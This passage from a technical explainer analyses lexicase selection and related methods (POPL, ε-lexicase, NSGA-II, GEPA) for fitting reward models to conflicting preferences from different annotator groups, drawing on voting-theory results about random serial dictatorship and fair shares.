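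Program 4 has the worst average error, but it ties for the lowest error on cases 1 and 2, so its chance of being selected is 0.21, about five times the 0.04 it would have in a tournament.

The same calculation works for any population. Let $S$ be the candidates in the pool, $T$ the cases not yet used, and $K_n$ the cases in $T$ on which candidate $n$ is the best in the pool or ties for best. Then

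$$P(n \mid S, T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \text{ is the only candidate in } S \\ 1/|S| & \text{if } T \text{ is empty} \\ \dfrac{1}{|T|}\displaystyle\sum_{t \in K_n} P\left(n \mid S_t,\, T \setminus \{t\}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $S_t$ contains the candidates that survive case $t$. The formula isn't a practical way to choose parents from a large population. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, cites a proof that calculating these probabilities is NP-hard. Running the filter is much easier.

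### Human comparisons as cases

POPL, the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, runs this filter on human comparisons. A reward model passes a comparison by giving the chosen response the higher reward. A policy passes by giving the chosen option the higher probability, which means that

$$\sum_{\text{chosen}} \log \pi(a \mid s) > \sum_{\text{rejected}} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where each sum runs over the actions $a$ in one option and the situations $s$ in which they occur. With language models, this test would tend to favour shorter responses, because every extra word lowers the total. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues evolved policies only for simulated grid and robot tasks, and for language they used reward models.

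POPL works like this:

1. Create a population of random candidates.
2. Shuffle the comparisons and go through them in that order, keeping only the candidates that pass each one. If nobody left in the pool passes a comparison, skip it and keep everyone.
3. Stop when one candidate is left or the comparisons run out, and choose a parent at random from those remaining.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, each time with the full population and a new shuffle, until there are as many parents as there were candidates.
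5. Copy the parents and add Gaussian noise to the copies. These form the next generation.
6. Repeat from step 2 until average performance stops improving or the planned number of generations is over.

In the language-model experiment, a population of 1,000 went through 100 generations. For the robot tasks, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01.

The pseudocode for POPL in the paper's appendix omits two steps that an implementation needs. It never restores the full pool between selection events, so the second event would start with only the survivors of the first. It also never replaces the old population with the chosen parents. The paper's main text and diagram make the intended procedure clear.

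Skipping a comparison that everyone fails is just the ordinary lexicase rule applied to pass/fail scores. If every candidate in the pool fails, they all tie for the lowest error, so they all stay. This rule is what lets POPL handle contradictions. Suppose the population contains these four candidates, and there are three comparisons:

| Candidate | Low-income student prefers the grant response | High-income student prefers the other response | Both prefer the correct deadline |
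|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | pass |
| B | fail | fail | pass |
| C | fail | pass | pass |
| D | pass | fail | fail |

If the low-income student's comparison comes first, A and D stay. Neither passes the high-income student's comparison, so POPL skips it whenever it comes up. The deadline comparison removes D, the candidate with the plain mistake, leaving A as the winner and settling the dispute in the low-income student's favour. If the high-income student's comparison comes first, C wins at once. If the deadline comparison comes first, it removes D, and the next comparison decides between A and C. A and C each win half of all events, and B and D never win.

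With more labels on a pair, a candidate's chance of winning follows the share of labels that favour its response. Suppose 30 of 100 labels on the grant pair favour the grant response, and the population contains only A and C, which agree on everything else. The first of these labels to be drawn decides the event, so A wins 30% of the time. A policy that maximises a single reward fitted to the same labels would never write the grant response. The 30% is still a share of labels rather than people, as it is with the averaged loss.

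But POPL can only select from the candidates it has. If random noise never produces a model that ranks the grant response higher, POPL can't select one using the low-income students' labels. The pseudocode also adds noise to every copy and doesn't keep the unchanged parents. Because the loop ends with this step, the final population consists of new variants that POPL hasn't tested on any comparison.

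### Continuous losses and ε-lexicase

Pass/fail scores suit the plain rule because they produce many ties. Hundreds of candidates can pass the first comparison, so later comparisons still have some to filter. If the score is the Bradley-Terry loss, two different reward models will almost never have exactly the same loss. The first comparison then leaves a single candidate, and the rest of the data has no influence on that selection. La Cava and colleagues observed this in regression problems, where plain lexicase selection did worse than tournament selection.

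Suppose two reward models both score the annotator's chosen response higher than the rejected one, one by 3.00 and the other by 2.99. Their losses are 0.0486 and 0.0491. The plain rule removes the second model for this tiny difference, even if it ranks every other pair correctly. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten also lowers its loss on every pair it ranks correctly, without changing its rankings. Pass/fail scores don't depend on the size of the gap.

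ε-lexicase selection deals with the missing ties by keeping every candidate whose error is within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ of the best error on case $t$. La Cava and colleagues set the tolerance automatically to the median absolute deviation of the errors:

$$\epsilon_t = \mathrm{median}\left(\left|\mathbf{e}_t - \mathrm{median}(\mathbf{e}_t)\right|\right)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ lists the candidates' errors on the case. They preferred this to the standard deviation because a few extreme errors hardly affect it. The tolerance shrinks when the population's errors on a case become more similar.

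There are three versions, which differ in whose errors they use:

| Version | Best error comes from | Tolerance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Whole population | Whole population |
| Semi-dynamic | Current pool | Whole population |
| Dynamic | Current pool | Current pool |

The static version can convert all errors to passes and fails once per generation and then run the plain algorithm. The dynamic version has to recalculate the tolerance after every filtering step.

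La Cava and colleagues compare the versions on nine imaginary models that all have the same average error, 2.26, so a tournament would choose each with probability 0.111.

| Model | Errors on cases 1 to 5 | Plain | Static | Semi-dynamic | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 1.1, 2.2, 3.0, 5.0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.1, 1.2, 2.0, 2.0, 6.0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.117 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.2, 1.0, 2.1, 1.0, 7.0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
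| 4 | 1.0, 2.1, 0.2, 0.0, 8.0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 1.1, 2.2, 0.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 1.2, 2.0, 0.1, 5.0, 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 7 | 2.0, 0.1, 1.2, 6.0, 2.0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 8 | 2.1, 0.2, 1.0, 7.0, 1.0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.217 |
| 9 | 2.2, 0.0, 1.1, 8.0, 0.0 | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.050 |

On case 1, the median error is 1.1 and the median distance from it is 0.9, so the tolerance is 0.9. Under the static version, models 1, 2 and 3 all pass. Model 1 has the lowest error of the three, but this no longer gives it an advantage. Models 2 and 3 also pass case 4, where model 1 fails, so model 1 is always eliminated. In the semi-dynamic version, model 1 has a small chance of being selected. If case 1 comes first, only these three models are left, and the best error among them on case 4 is 1.0. Model 1's error of 3.0 exceeds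 that by exactly the tolerance of 2.0, so it stays.

In regression experiments on eight datasets, the three versions did not differ significantly in overall ranking. The semi-dynamic version generally used the most cases per selection event, and the dynamic version used the fewest.

A tolerance can also undo the protection of specialists. On the low-income student's case in the Pell Grant example, A, B and C have losses of 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05. The median is 0.69 and the median distance from it is 0.64, so the threshold is 0.05 + 0.64 = 0.69, which B just meets. On the high-income student's case, A and C swap losses, so B meets that threshold too. In either order, the first case removes one specialist and the second removes the other, so B wins every event in all three versions.

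Adding equal numbers of copies of A and C doesn't change this result. But if C outnumbers A and B together, more than half the losses on each case are identical, so the tolerance falls to zero and B loses every selection event. Whether ε-lexicase selection favours the compromise or the specialists can therefore depend on how many candidates of each kind are in the population.

When comparisons are scored pass or fail, using the median absolute deviation as the tolerance gives the same result as the plain rule. The median absolute deviation of scores that are all 0 or 1 is 0, or 0.5 if exactly half the candidates pass, and a failing candidate is a full point behind a passing one.

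Aldeia replaces the tolerance around the best error with a search for a natural gap in the errors. The method splits the errors on a case at the threshold $\tau$ that minimises

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(l)}{|l|} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{|r|}$$

where $l$ contains the errors below $\tau$ and $r$ the rest, and it keeps the candidates in $l$. This sounds well suited to contested comparisons, on which the losses may form two clusters, but Aldeia tested it on regression problems and not on preferences. There it kept more candidates at each step than the usual tolerance did, so choosing a parent took more cases.

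### Non-dominated sorting and crowding distance

Before lexicase selection, some methods, such as implicit fitness sharing, gave more weight to cases that few candidates solve. This can help a specialist on a difficult case, but the weighted errors are still added into one total. La Cava and colleagues add that implicit fitness sharing measures the difficulty of each case separately, while lexicase selection also favours candidates that do well on unusual combinations of cases.

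NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, avoids the sum by comparing whole rows of scores. It was designed for problems with several objectives, such as cost and safety, but a developer could treat each comparison as an objective. In each generation, it combines the $N$ parents with their $N$ offspring and decides which $N$ survive:

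1. Put every candidate that no other candidate dominates in the first front.
2. Set these aside, find the candidates that nobody in the remainder dominates, and put them in the second front. Continue until every candidate has a front.
3. Accept whole fronts in order until the next one would exceed $N$ places.
4. Fill the remaining places with the candidates from that front that have the largest crowding distance. *A First Runtime Analysis of the NSGA-II on a Multimodal Problem* (2022) specifies random choice between equal distances.

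Crowding distance measures how different a candidate's scores are from those of its neighbours. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front by score and gives the candidates at both ends an infinite distance. For every other candidate, it divides the gap between the two neighbours' scores by the full range of scores, then adds the results for all objectives.

In the Pell Grant example, A, B and C are all in the first front. A and C have infinite distance, and B has a distance of 1 on each case, or 2 in total. If there are only two places, A and C get them. With a third place, B also survives, which could never happen under plain lexicase selection. This could suit a developer who wants a compromise candidate as well as the specialists. NSGA-II also keeps good parents unchanged, whereas POPL adds noise to every copy.

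Sorting candidates into fronts works poorly with as many comparisons as preference data contains. One of the problems on which Deb and colleagues tested NSGA-II had five objectives, but a preference dataset has thousands of comparisons. With so many, most candidates are better than any given rival on at least one, so nearly all of them land in the first front and the sorting barely separates them. Even Spector's five programs all land in the first front, because none dominates another.

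Selection then depends on the crowding distance, which handles ties badly. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) points out that the distance depends on how the sort orders equal scores, and proposes a replacement. Four of Spector's programs tie on case 2. Program 2's total distance is about 2.17, 3.17 or infinity, depending on where the sort places it among them. Pass/fail comparisons have only two possible scores, so almost every position in every sort is arbitrary.

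### GEPA's sampling rule

GEPA applies a related idea to prompts. In this method, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present in *GEPA*, a language model reads records of how a system performed, including error messages and other feedback, and rewrites one of its prompts. Each version of the prompts is a candidate. To choose which one to revise next, GEPA does the following:

1. For each test instance, list the candidates that achieve the highest score on it.
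2. Remove any candidate that another listed candidate dominates.
3. Count the instances on which each remaining candidate is best or ties for best.
4. Choose a candidate with probability proportional to its count.

None of Spector's five programs dominates another, so all of them remain. Program 2 is among the best on one case and each of the others on two, so GEPA selects program 2 with probability 1/9 and each of the others with probability 2/9. GEPA's rule counts each case separately, so a program can be selected even if it only ties for best on one case. Lexicase selection would then use the other cases to choose between program 2 and the programs it tied with.

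Without ties, the two rules are identical, because a candidate's chance of being chosen is the share of cases on which it is best. Pass/fail comparisons produce many ties, and the rules can then treat a minority quite differently. Suppose everyone agrees on 1,000 comparisons, and another 100 labels on one pair split 70/30. The population has two candidates that both pass the 1,000, but one sides with the majority on the disputed pair and the other with the minority. They are best or tied for best on 1,070 and 1,030 cases, so GEPA's rule chooses the minority's candidate 49% of the time. Lexicase selection chooses it 30% of the time, because comparisons that both candidates pass don't eliminate either one.

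Now suppose nine slightly different candidates all side with the majority and have identical scores. Each has a count of 1,070, so the minority candidate's chance of selection under GEPA's rule drops to under 10%. Under lexicase selection it stays at 30%, because the nine share the majority's 70%. Lexicase selection is therefore the safer choice when many candidates side with the majority.

GEPA also uses averages before and after this rule. A new prompt enters the pool only if its average score on a small batch of examples is higher than its parent's. A revision that serves the minority better could fail this test if the batch contains mostly majority preferences. At the end, GEPA returns the single prompt with the best average.

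*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other kinds of text, such as program code, and adds a mode that returns the best candidate for each task separately. If each group's preferences formed a task, every group could get its own prompt, but the developer would need to know which group each comparison belongs to.

### Gradient lexicase selection

POPL varies its candidates with random noise, which is inefficient for networks with many weights. Ding and Spector (2022), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection*, use gradient descent to create the variation instead:

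1. Make $p$ identical copies of a network.
2. Divide the training data at random into $p$ subsets that don't overlap.
3. Train each copy on its own subset by ordinary gradient descent.
4. Shuffle the training data and filter the copies one example at a time, removing those that give the wrong answer.
5. Copy the winner $p$ times and start again.

Ding and Spector used four copies for their main experiments, which were on image classification. When all the remaining copies get an example wrong, lexicase selection keeps them all and continues to the next example. This can take a long time early in training, when hardly any answers are right, so gradient lexicase selection instead picks one of the remaining copies at random and ends the selection event.

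This shortcut would be harmful with conflicting preferences. In the example with four candidates, A and D remain after the low-income student's comparison, and both fail the high-income student's. If the high-income student's comparison came next, selection would end with a random choice between A and D, and D could become a parent without being tested on the deadline comparison, which it gets wrong.

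The method also produces only one network, because a single winner replaces all the copies in every round. Each copy still trains on an averaged loss. If 30% of the labels on the grant pair favour the grant response, about 30% of those in a large random subset will too, so all the copies learn roughly the same reward gap and none specialises in the minority preference for the filter to select. A developer could give each copy the labels of different annotators, but this would require annotator identifiers, and Ding and Spector tested only random subsets.

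## Which candidates survive selection and which are lost

Some candidates can never become parents under lexicase selection, no matter how many selection events are run. A developer who wants to protect a minority also needs to know how often the candidate that specializes in that minority's preferences is selected. Many useful results on this come from voting theory, where researchers study the same procedure under a different name.

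### Only Pareto-optimal candidates can win

La Cava and colleagues proved that no other candidate in the population dominates any winner of a plain lexicase selection event, and that every winner has or ties for the lowest error on at least one case. The second property follows directly from the procedure, because the first case filters the whole population and leaves only the candidates with the lowest error on that case.

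A dominated candidate can't win. If candidate X dominates candidate Y, X's error is never higher than Y's and is lower on at least one case.

1. X and Y both start in the pool.
2. Whenever Y survives a case, Y has the lowest error in the pool. X's error is no higher, so X survives too. No case can remove X and keep Y.
3. While both are in the pool, the event can't stop early. It continues until it reaches a case on which X has the lower error, and this case removes Y if no earlier one did.

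In the Pell Grant example with four reward models, A dominates both B and D, which is why neither of them ever won.

With preference data, the condition that a candidate have or tie for the lowest error on at least one case excludes very few candidates. B meets it because it passes the deadline comparison and so ties for the lowest error there. If the data contain many comparisons on which everyone agrees, almost every candidate will be among the best on at least one of them.

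A candidate can also have both properties and still have no chance of winning, like program 2 in Spector's example. So the theorem can rule a candidate out but can't guarantee it a place among the parents. It also compares candidates only with the rest of the population, so a reward model with obvious faults can win if the population contains nothing better.

### Comparisons as voters

Random serial dictatorship is a voting rule for choosing one of several alternatives. *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) defines it as a procedure that takes the voters in random order. The first voter keeps the alternatives they like best, the next keeps their favourites among those, and so on through the last voter.

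This is lexicase selection with cases as voters and candidates as alternatives, where each voter prefers the candidates with the lowest error on its case. The two differ only in how they handle exact ties. Aziz, Brandt and Brill assume that no two alternatives are equally good for every voter, so one alternative always remains, while lexicase selection picks at random among candidates still tied at the end.

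*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) contains a voting-theory version of the theorem about Pareto-optimality. The winner is Pareto-optimal because, if some alternative dominated it, the first voter in the order who wasn't indifferent between the two would have kept that alternative and removed the winner.

The voting rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Lexicase selection loses this protection against annotators because each label is a separate voter, so an annotator who labels 50 pairs counts as 50 voters and can coordinate those votes. Allan Gibbard proved that if voters have no ties in their preferences, the only strategyproof rules that never choose a dominated alternative are random dictatorships, in which a randomly drawn voter's favourite wins. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency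 for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) starts from this theorem.

### Every Pareto-optimal candidate has a chance under pass/fail scores

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study voters who either like or dislike each alternative, which corresponds to scoring each comparison as pass or fail. Under this restriction, every undominated alternative has a positive chance of winning.

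The same argument applies to lexicase selection. Suppose the random order begins with all the comparisons that some Pareto-optimal candidate passes. The candidate survives all of them. Any rival that also survives must pass the same comparisons, and it can't pass any others, because it would then dominate the candidate. Only candidates with identical scores remain, and lexicase selection picks one of them at random.

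With pass/fail scores, a candidate can win if and only if no other candidate dominates it. Program 2 cannot win because its errors are graded, which allows it to be second best on a case.

A positive chance can still be negligible. If a candidate passes 10 of 100 comparisons, the probability that those 10 all come first is about one in 17 trillion. The candidate may also win under other orders, but the argument doesn't establish how often.

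### Fair shares for groups

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin also prove a much stronger guarantee, which they call unanimous fair share. If 10% of the voters have identical preferences, there is at least a 10% chance that the chosen alternative is one they like. This is because a member of the group comes first in the random order 10% of the time and keeps only alternatives that the whole group likes.

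If a group of annotators supplied 10% of the comparisons, the guarantee means that the winning candidate passes all of the group's comparisons in at least 10% of selection events. The guarantee applies only to voters with identical preferences, so every candidate in the population must pass either all of the group's comparisons or none. At least one candidate must pass them all, because Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin exclude voters who dislike every alternative.

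The guaranteed share depends on the group's share of the comparisons on which candidates differ, so it can be larger than the group's share of the dataset. Comparisons that every candidate passes have no effect on the outcome, just as voters who like every alternative have none. In the earlier example with 1,000 undisputed comparisons, 30 of the 1,100 labels, or 2.7%, favoured the minority's response, but the minority's candidate won 30% of selection events.

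Few real groups will meet the all-or-none condition once they have labelled more than a few pairs, because some reward model in the population will pass most of a group's comparisons and fail the rest. Groups that don't meet the condition still have a weaker guarantee. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting*, Aziz, Lu and colleagues (2023) define group fair share for elections with any number of winners and prove that letting a random voter choose satisfies it. With a single winner, group fair share means that for any group making up 10% of voters, at least 10% of the time the winner is an alternative that at least one member of the group likes.

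Lexicase selection also meets this condition, because the winner always passes the first comparison in the order if any candidate does. But the condition does little for a minority that supplied 100 comparisons, because a candidate that passes one of them and fails the other 99 still meets it.

### How hard it is to calculate a candidate's chances

The recursive formula from the previous section gives the exact probability that a candidate wins. It is easy to apply if candidates never tie, since the first case decides every event, or if all $N$ candidates always tie, since each wins with probability $1/N$. Preference data lie between these extremes, and the calculation may then have to follow a huge number of possible case orders, since even 20 cases can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways.

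Dolson (2023), in *Calculating lexicase selection probabilities is NP-Hard*, proved that no fast general method exists for calculating these probabilities unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The proof converts satisfiability, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about selection. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a list true. Dolson gives each variable two cases, one for true and one for false, and whichever comes first in the random order sets the variable's value. One specially constructed candidate can win only if these values make every clause true. A fast way to tell whether this candidate can win would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

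Dolson carries out this construction for ε-lexicase selection and then converts it to the plain version. The paper concludes that it is hard even to determine whether a candidate has any chance at all. For plain lexicase selection, this contradicts Aziz, Brandt and Brill, who had given a fast test for exactly this question under random serial dictatorship:

1. Among the unused cases, find one on which the candidate has the lowest error in the current pool, or ties for it. If no such case exists, the candidate can't win.
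2. Filter the pool with this case and return to step 1. If the cases run out, the candidate can win.

The test can use any suitable case first, because filtering with a case that the candidate survives removes only rivals, and a candidate that is best in a pool remains best when rivals are removed. The test shows in two steps that program 2 can't be selected. The program ties for best only on case 2, and among the four programs that survive this case, it is not best on any other.

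This argument is short and easy to check, so Dolson's conversion from the tolerant version to the plain one must contain a mistake, unless P = NP. The result for ε-lexicase selection isn't affected. If the tolerance is measured from the best error in the current pool, removing the best candidate raises the threshold. Rivals can then survive a case that would have eliminated them earlier, so the order in which the test uses the cases would matter.

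The exact probabilities are hard to calculate for plain lexicase selection. Aziz, Brandt and Brill proved that the calculation is #P-complete even with pass/fail scores, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a satisfiability problem. Determining whether a candidate's chance exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. A developer can quickly check whether the minority's specialist can win at all, but has to estimate how often it wins.

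The simplest way to estimate a candidate's chance of selection is to run the filter many times. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of a 1% chance is usually accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. For small populations, Dolson speeds up the exact calculation by discarding dominated candidates and cases on which all remaining candidates tie, and by calculating the chances directly once only two candidates remain.

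Ding, Pantridge and Spector (2023), in *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection*, approximate the probabilities without running any events. For each case, they divide the chance of winning among the candidates with the best score, in proportion to the number of cases on which each is best overall. They then average over all cases. For Spector's five programs, this method gives these results:

| Program | Exact chance | Approximation |
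|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The approximation gives program 2 a small chance because it assigns a positive probability to every candidate with the two properties in La Cava and colleagues' theorem.

### A compromise between two specialists

Brandt and colleagues name the inability to compromise as the main disadvantage of random dictatorships. Voters may disagree strongly about the best alternative but share a second choice that would be reasonable for everyone. A random dictatorship will never choose that alternative.

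The same can happen to reward models. Suppose there are two groups, and each candidate has the same error on all of a group's cases:

| Candidate | Error on group 1's cases | Error on group 2's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for group 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist for group 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under plain lexicase selection, filtering on the first case always leaves a single specialist. The compromise candidate therefore never wins, even though it is nearly as good as each specialist on that specialist's own cases and far better on the other cases.

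A tolerance of 0.1 reverses the result. The compromise now survives every case, like B in the Pell Grant example, while each group's cases remove the other group's specialist. The compromise therefore wins every event. The automatic tolerance based on the median absolute deviation is also 0.1 here. With one candidate of each kind, the automatic tolerance favours the compromise whenever its error is closer to the best error than to the worst.

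A tolerance also weakens the theorem about Pareto-optimality. La Cava and colleagues extend the theorem to static and semi-dynamic ε-lexicase selection, but only with a looser notion of dominance. One candidate must beat another by at least the tolerance on every case, and by more than that on at least one, to rule it out. If the population also contained a better compromise with an error of 0.05 on each case, both compromises would survive every case at a tolerance of 0.1, and the worse one would win half of the selection events.

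In *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024) give the example of someone choosing a car by quality and price. Most buyers want something in between, but lexicase selection would offer only the most expensive car or the one with the lowest quality. The paper calls lexicase selection "clearly the wrong algorithm" for anyone who wants a perfect compromise, but adds that few people probably want such a compromise among 100 objectives. Preference data may contain thousands of comparisons from only two groups. If each candidate has the same error on all of a group's comparisons, lexicase selection can choose only a candidate with the lowest error for one group or the other.

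A developer might look for another rule that gives the compromise a better chance, but Brandt and colleagues show that this chance is limited if the rule must be strategyproof. If three equally large groups each rank their own specialist first and the compromise second, the compromise beats each specialist by two votes to one. Yet no strategyproof rule can guarantee a candidate that wins all its pairwise votes a chance above $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of alternatives, or one half with these four candidates. This limit matters less for preference data, since annotators rarely know enough about the training process to manipulate it.

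### A compromise with pass/fail scores

When comparisons are scored pass or fail, a compromise can win under the plain rule, and it can crowd out the minority's specialist. Suppose a minority supplied 10% of a large set of comparisons. Each specialist passes all of its own group's comparisons and none of the other group's, and the compromise passes 90% of both. The first comparison leads to one of four situations:

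| First comparison | Probability | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| From the minority, compromise fails | 0.01 | Minority specialist |
| From the minority, compromise passes | 0.09 | Minority specialist and compromise |
| From the majority, compromise fails | 0.09 | Majority specialist |
| From the majority, compromise passes | 0.81 | Majority specialist and compromise |

When two candidates are left, the next comparison that only one of them passes decides which one survives. The minority specialist beats the compromise on the minority comparisons that the compromise fails, which make up 1% of the dataset, and loses to it on the majority comparisons that the compromise passes, which make up 81%. So the minority specialist wins one time in 82. The majority specialist and the compromise each have the advantage on 9% of the dataset, so each wins half of their contests.

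The overall chances are therefore

$$\begin{aligned} P(\text{minority specialist}) &= 0.01 + 0.09 \cdot \tfrac{1}{82} \approx 0.011 \\ P(\text{majority specialist}) &= 0.09 + 0.81 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.495 \\ P(\text{compromise}) &= 0.09 \cdot \tfrac{81}{82} + 0.81 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.494 \end{aligned}$$

One of the minority's comparisons comes first in 10% of selection events, but the minority's specialist wins only 1.1% of all events. In a population of 1,000, it is therefore chosen as a parent about 11 times per generation instead of 100.

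More generally, if the minority's share of comparisons is $m$ and the compromise passes a share $c$ of each group's comparisons, the minority specialist wins with probability

$$m\left[(1-c) + c\,\frac{m(1-c)}{m(1-c) + (1-m)c}\right]$$

For a minority with 10% of the comparisons, the chances change with the quality of the compromise like this:

| Share of each group's comparisons that the compromise passes | Minority specialist | Majority specialist | Compromise |
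|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 85.5% | 9% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 91.6% |

Larger groups lose their specialists in the same way. With two groups of equal size and a compromise that passes 90% of each, each specialist wins only 9.5% of events.

A group's share of the comparisons determines how often one of its comparisons comes first, but not how often its specialist wins. In this example, the share is an upper limit on how often the minority specialist wins, because that specialist fails every majority comparison and can win only when a minority comparison comes first. Even then, it usually loses to the compromise.

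The minority may not object to the compromise, because the winning candidate passes on average about 46% of the minority's comparisons when the compromise is in the population and only 10% when it isn't. This is good for a developer who will deploy a single model for everyone, but worse for one who wants the final set to contain the minority's own model, since the compromise takes most of the places that model would have had.

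Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin recommend another voting rule, the Conditional Utilitarian rule, but it does no better for the specialist. A voter drawn at random chooses, from the alternatives they like, the one liked by the most other voters. The rule gives the same unanimous fair share and is easy to calculate. In the example, the minority specialist would win 1% of the time and the other two candidates 49.5% each.

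A compromise can pass 90% of both groups' comparisons only if the groups labelled mostly different pairs. If both groups labelled the same pairs and always disagreed, a reward model could match only one group's label on each pair. A compromise that treats the groups equally would then pass at most half of each group's comparisons, as in the second row of the table. If the groups labelled entirely different pairs, a candidate might pass all the comparisons of both. It would then dominate both specialists, so neither could ever be selected. This possibility undermines the main theoretical argument for POPL.

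### The theorem behind POPL

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues justify POPL with a theorem about hidden context groups, which they define as sets of annotators who rank all the options in the data identically. According to the theorem, if the labels contain no noise, the optimal policy for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to everyone's comparisons. If this is true, every group's optimal policy can be found by searching among Pareto-optimal candidates.

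Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They assume that the optimal policy for some group is not Pareto-optimal. A rival then does at least as well on every comparison, including all of the group's own. They conclude that the rival would be the group's optimal policy, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem's formal statement uses an unusual definition of Pareto-optimality, under which a policy must be the only one that passes some comparison. Candidate A from the Pell Grant example doesn't meet this definition, because D also passes the low-income student's comparison, and B and C also pass the deadline comparison. Yet no candidate dominates A, and A wins half of all selection events. If all possible policies are considered, none can meet the definition, because a tiny change to a policy's probabilities produces another policy that passes the same comparisons. The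 proof relies on the ordinary definition, so it is fairest to read the theorem as using that definition too.

The proof also assumes that a group's optimal policy passes all of the group's comparisons. This is true for reward models when there is no noise, because the group's true rewards rank every pair as the group does. It can be false for policies, because an optimal policy may always write the single best response. That policy gives any two worse responses a probability of zero, so it fails a comparison between them because it doesn't rank the chosen one higher. The assumption requires a policy that also ranks the responses it would rarely write.

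The most serious gap is in the final step. A rival can dominate the group's model without contradiction by tying with it on the group's own comparisons and doing better on comparisons from other groups.

Suppose low-income students labelled five pairs of responses about paying for college, and high-income students labelled five different pairs. On all ten pairs, the two groups would disagree. A third reward model has simply memorised every label:

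| Reward model | Low-income students' labels passed | High-income students' labels passed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income students' own model | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| High-income students' own model | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Memorising model | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The memorising model dominates both groups' models and, if it is in the population, wins every selection event. Training on the averaged loss would also favour it, so lexicase selection gives the minority no advantage over averaging here. The memorising model is no use to either group, because nothing it learned from the ten pairs determines whether it will rank the grant response higher on a new question.

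The theorem is correct if both groups labelled every pair on which they disagree. A rival that passes all of the low-income students' labels then fails every opposite label from the high-income students, so it gains nothing on those pairs. A few shared pairs aren't enough, because if both groups labelled only one of the ten pairs, a rival could match the low-income students' label on that pair, memorise the other nine labels, and still dominate the low-income students' model.

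Labels can also contradict each other without sharing a pair. If low-income students prefer response $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, and high-income students prefer $c$ to $a$, no reward model can pass all three comparisons, because they form a cycle. A group's model is Pareto-optimal among all possible reward models only if every label it fails would create a cycle with the labels it passes. A cycle requires several comparisons among responses to the same prompt. If each prompt has two responses and one label, no cycle can form and a sufficiently flexible model can pass every label.

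Any conflict between groups must then come from limits on what a reward model can learn. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues partly recognise this. They call two preferences contradictory if regularisation, a penalty on complicated models, makes a policy that satisfies both less likely than one that satisfies either, and they note that a policy satisfying both would be more likely without it. But their theorem compares each group's policy with all possible policies, including the memorising ones that regularisation would discourage. POPL's selection step also lacks such a penalty, since it only checks whether each candidate passes.

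The kind of model POPL varies limits it in practice. For language, it changes only the last layer, so the reward is a weighted sum of features computed by the rest of the network. If the only relevant feature were whether a response mentions financial aid, a positive weight would fit the low-income students' labels on every pair, and a negative weight would fit the high-income students' labels. No single weight would fit both groups' labels, so both specialists would be Pareto-optimal even though the groups never labelled the same pair.

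This protection weakens as the number of features grows. A last layer with $d$ features can pass up to $d$ comparisons whatever their labels, provided that the differences in features between the paired responses are linearly independent. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used has 4,096 such features, so a single set of weights might pass every one of a few thousand comparisons. However, POPL searches with random noise, which is unlikely to find weights that fit thousands of arbitrary labels, so specialists may survive even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

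Label noise can also let another model dominate a group's true reward function. If a low-income student once picks the wrong deadline, that function fails the comparison. A model that reproduces the mistake and otherwise agrees with the true function then dominates it, unless another annotator labelled the same pair correctly.

Before running POPL, a developer can check for this problem by training a single reward model, of the kind they plan to use, on all the comparisons. If that model matches nearly all of its training labels, one candidate could dominate every group's own model. The developer can then restrict the model further, for example by using fewer features, or ask several annotators to label the same pairs.

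## Setting population size and tolerance when labels are noisy

Each generation contains only offspring of the selected parents, so a candidate that specializes in a minority's preferences must win selection in every generation. If it fails once, its line ends and the specialist must be rediscovered. A larger population makes this less likely because it has more selection events per generation, but it also helps candidates that merely fit a mistaken label survive.

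### The chance of lasting many generations

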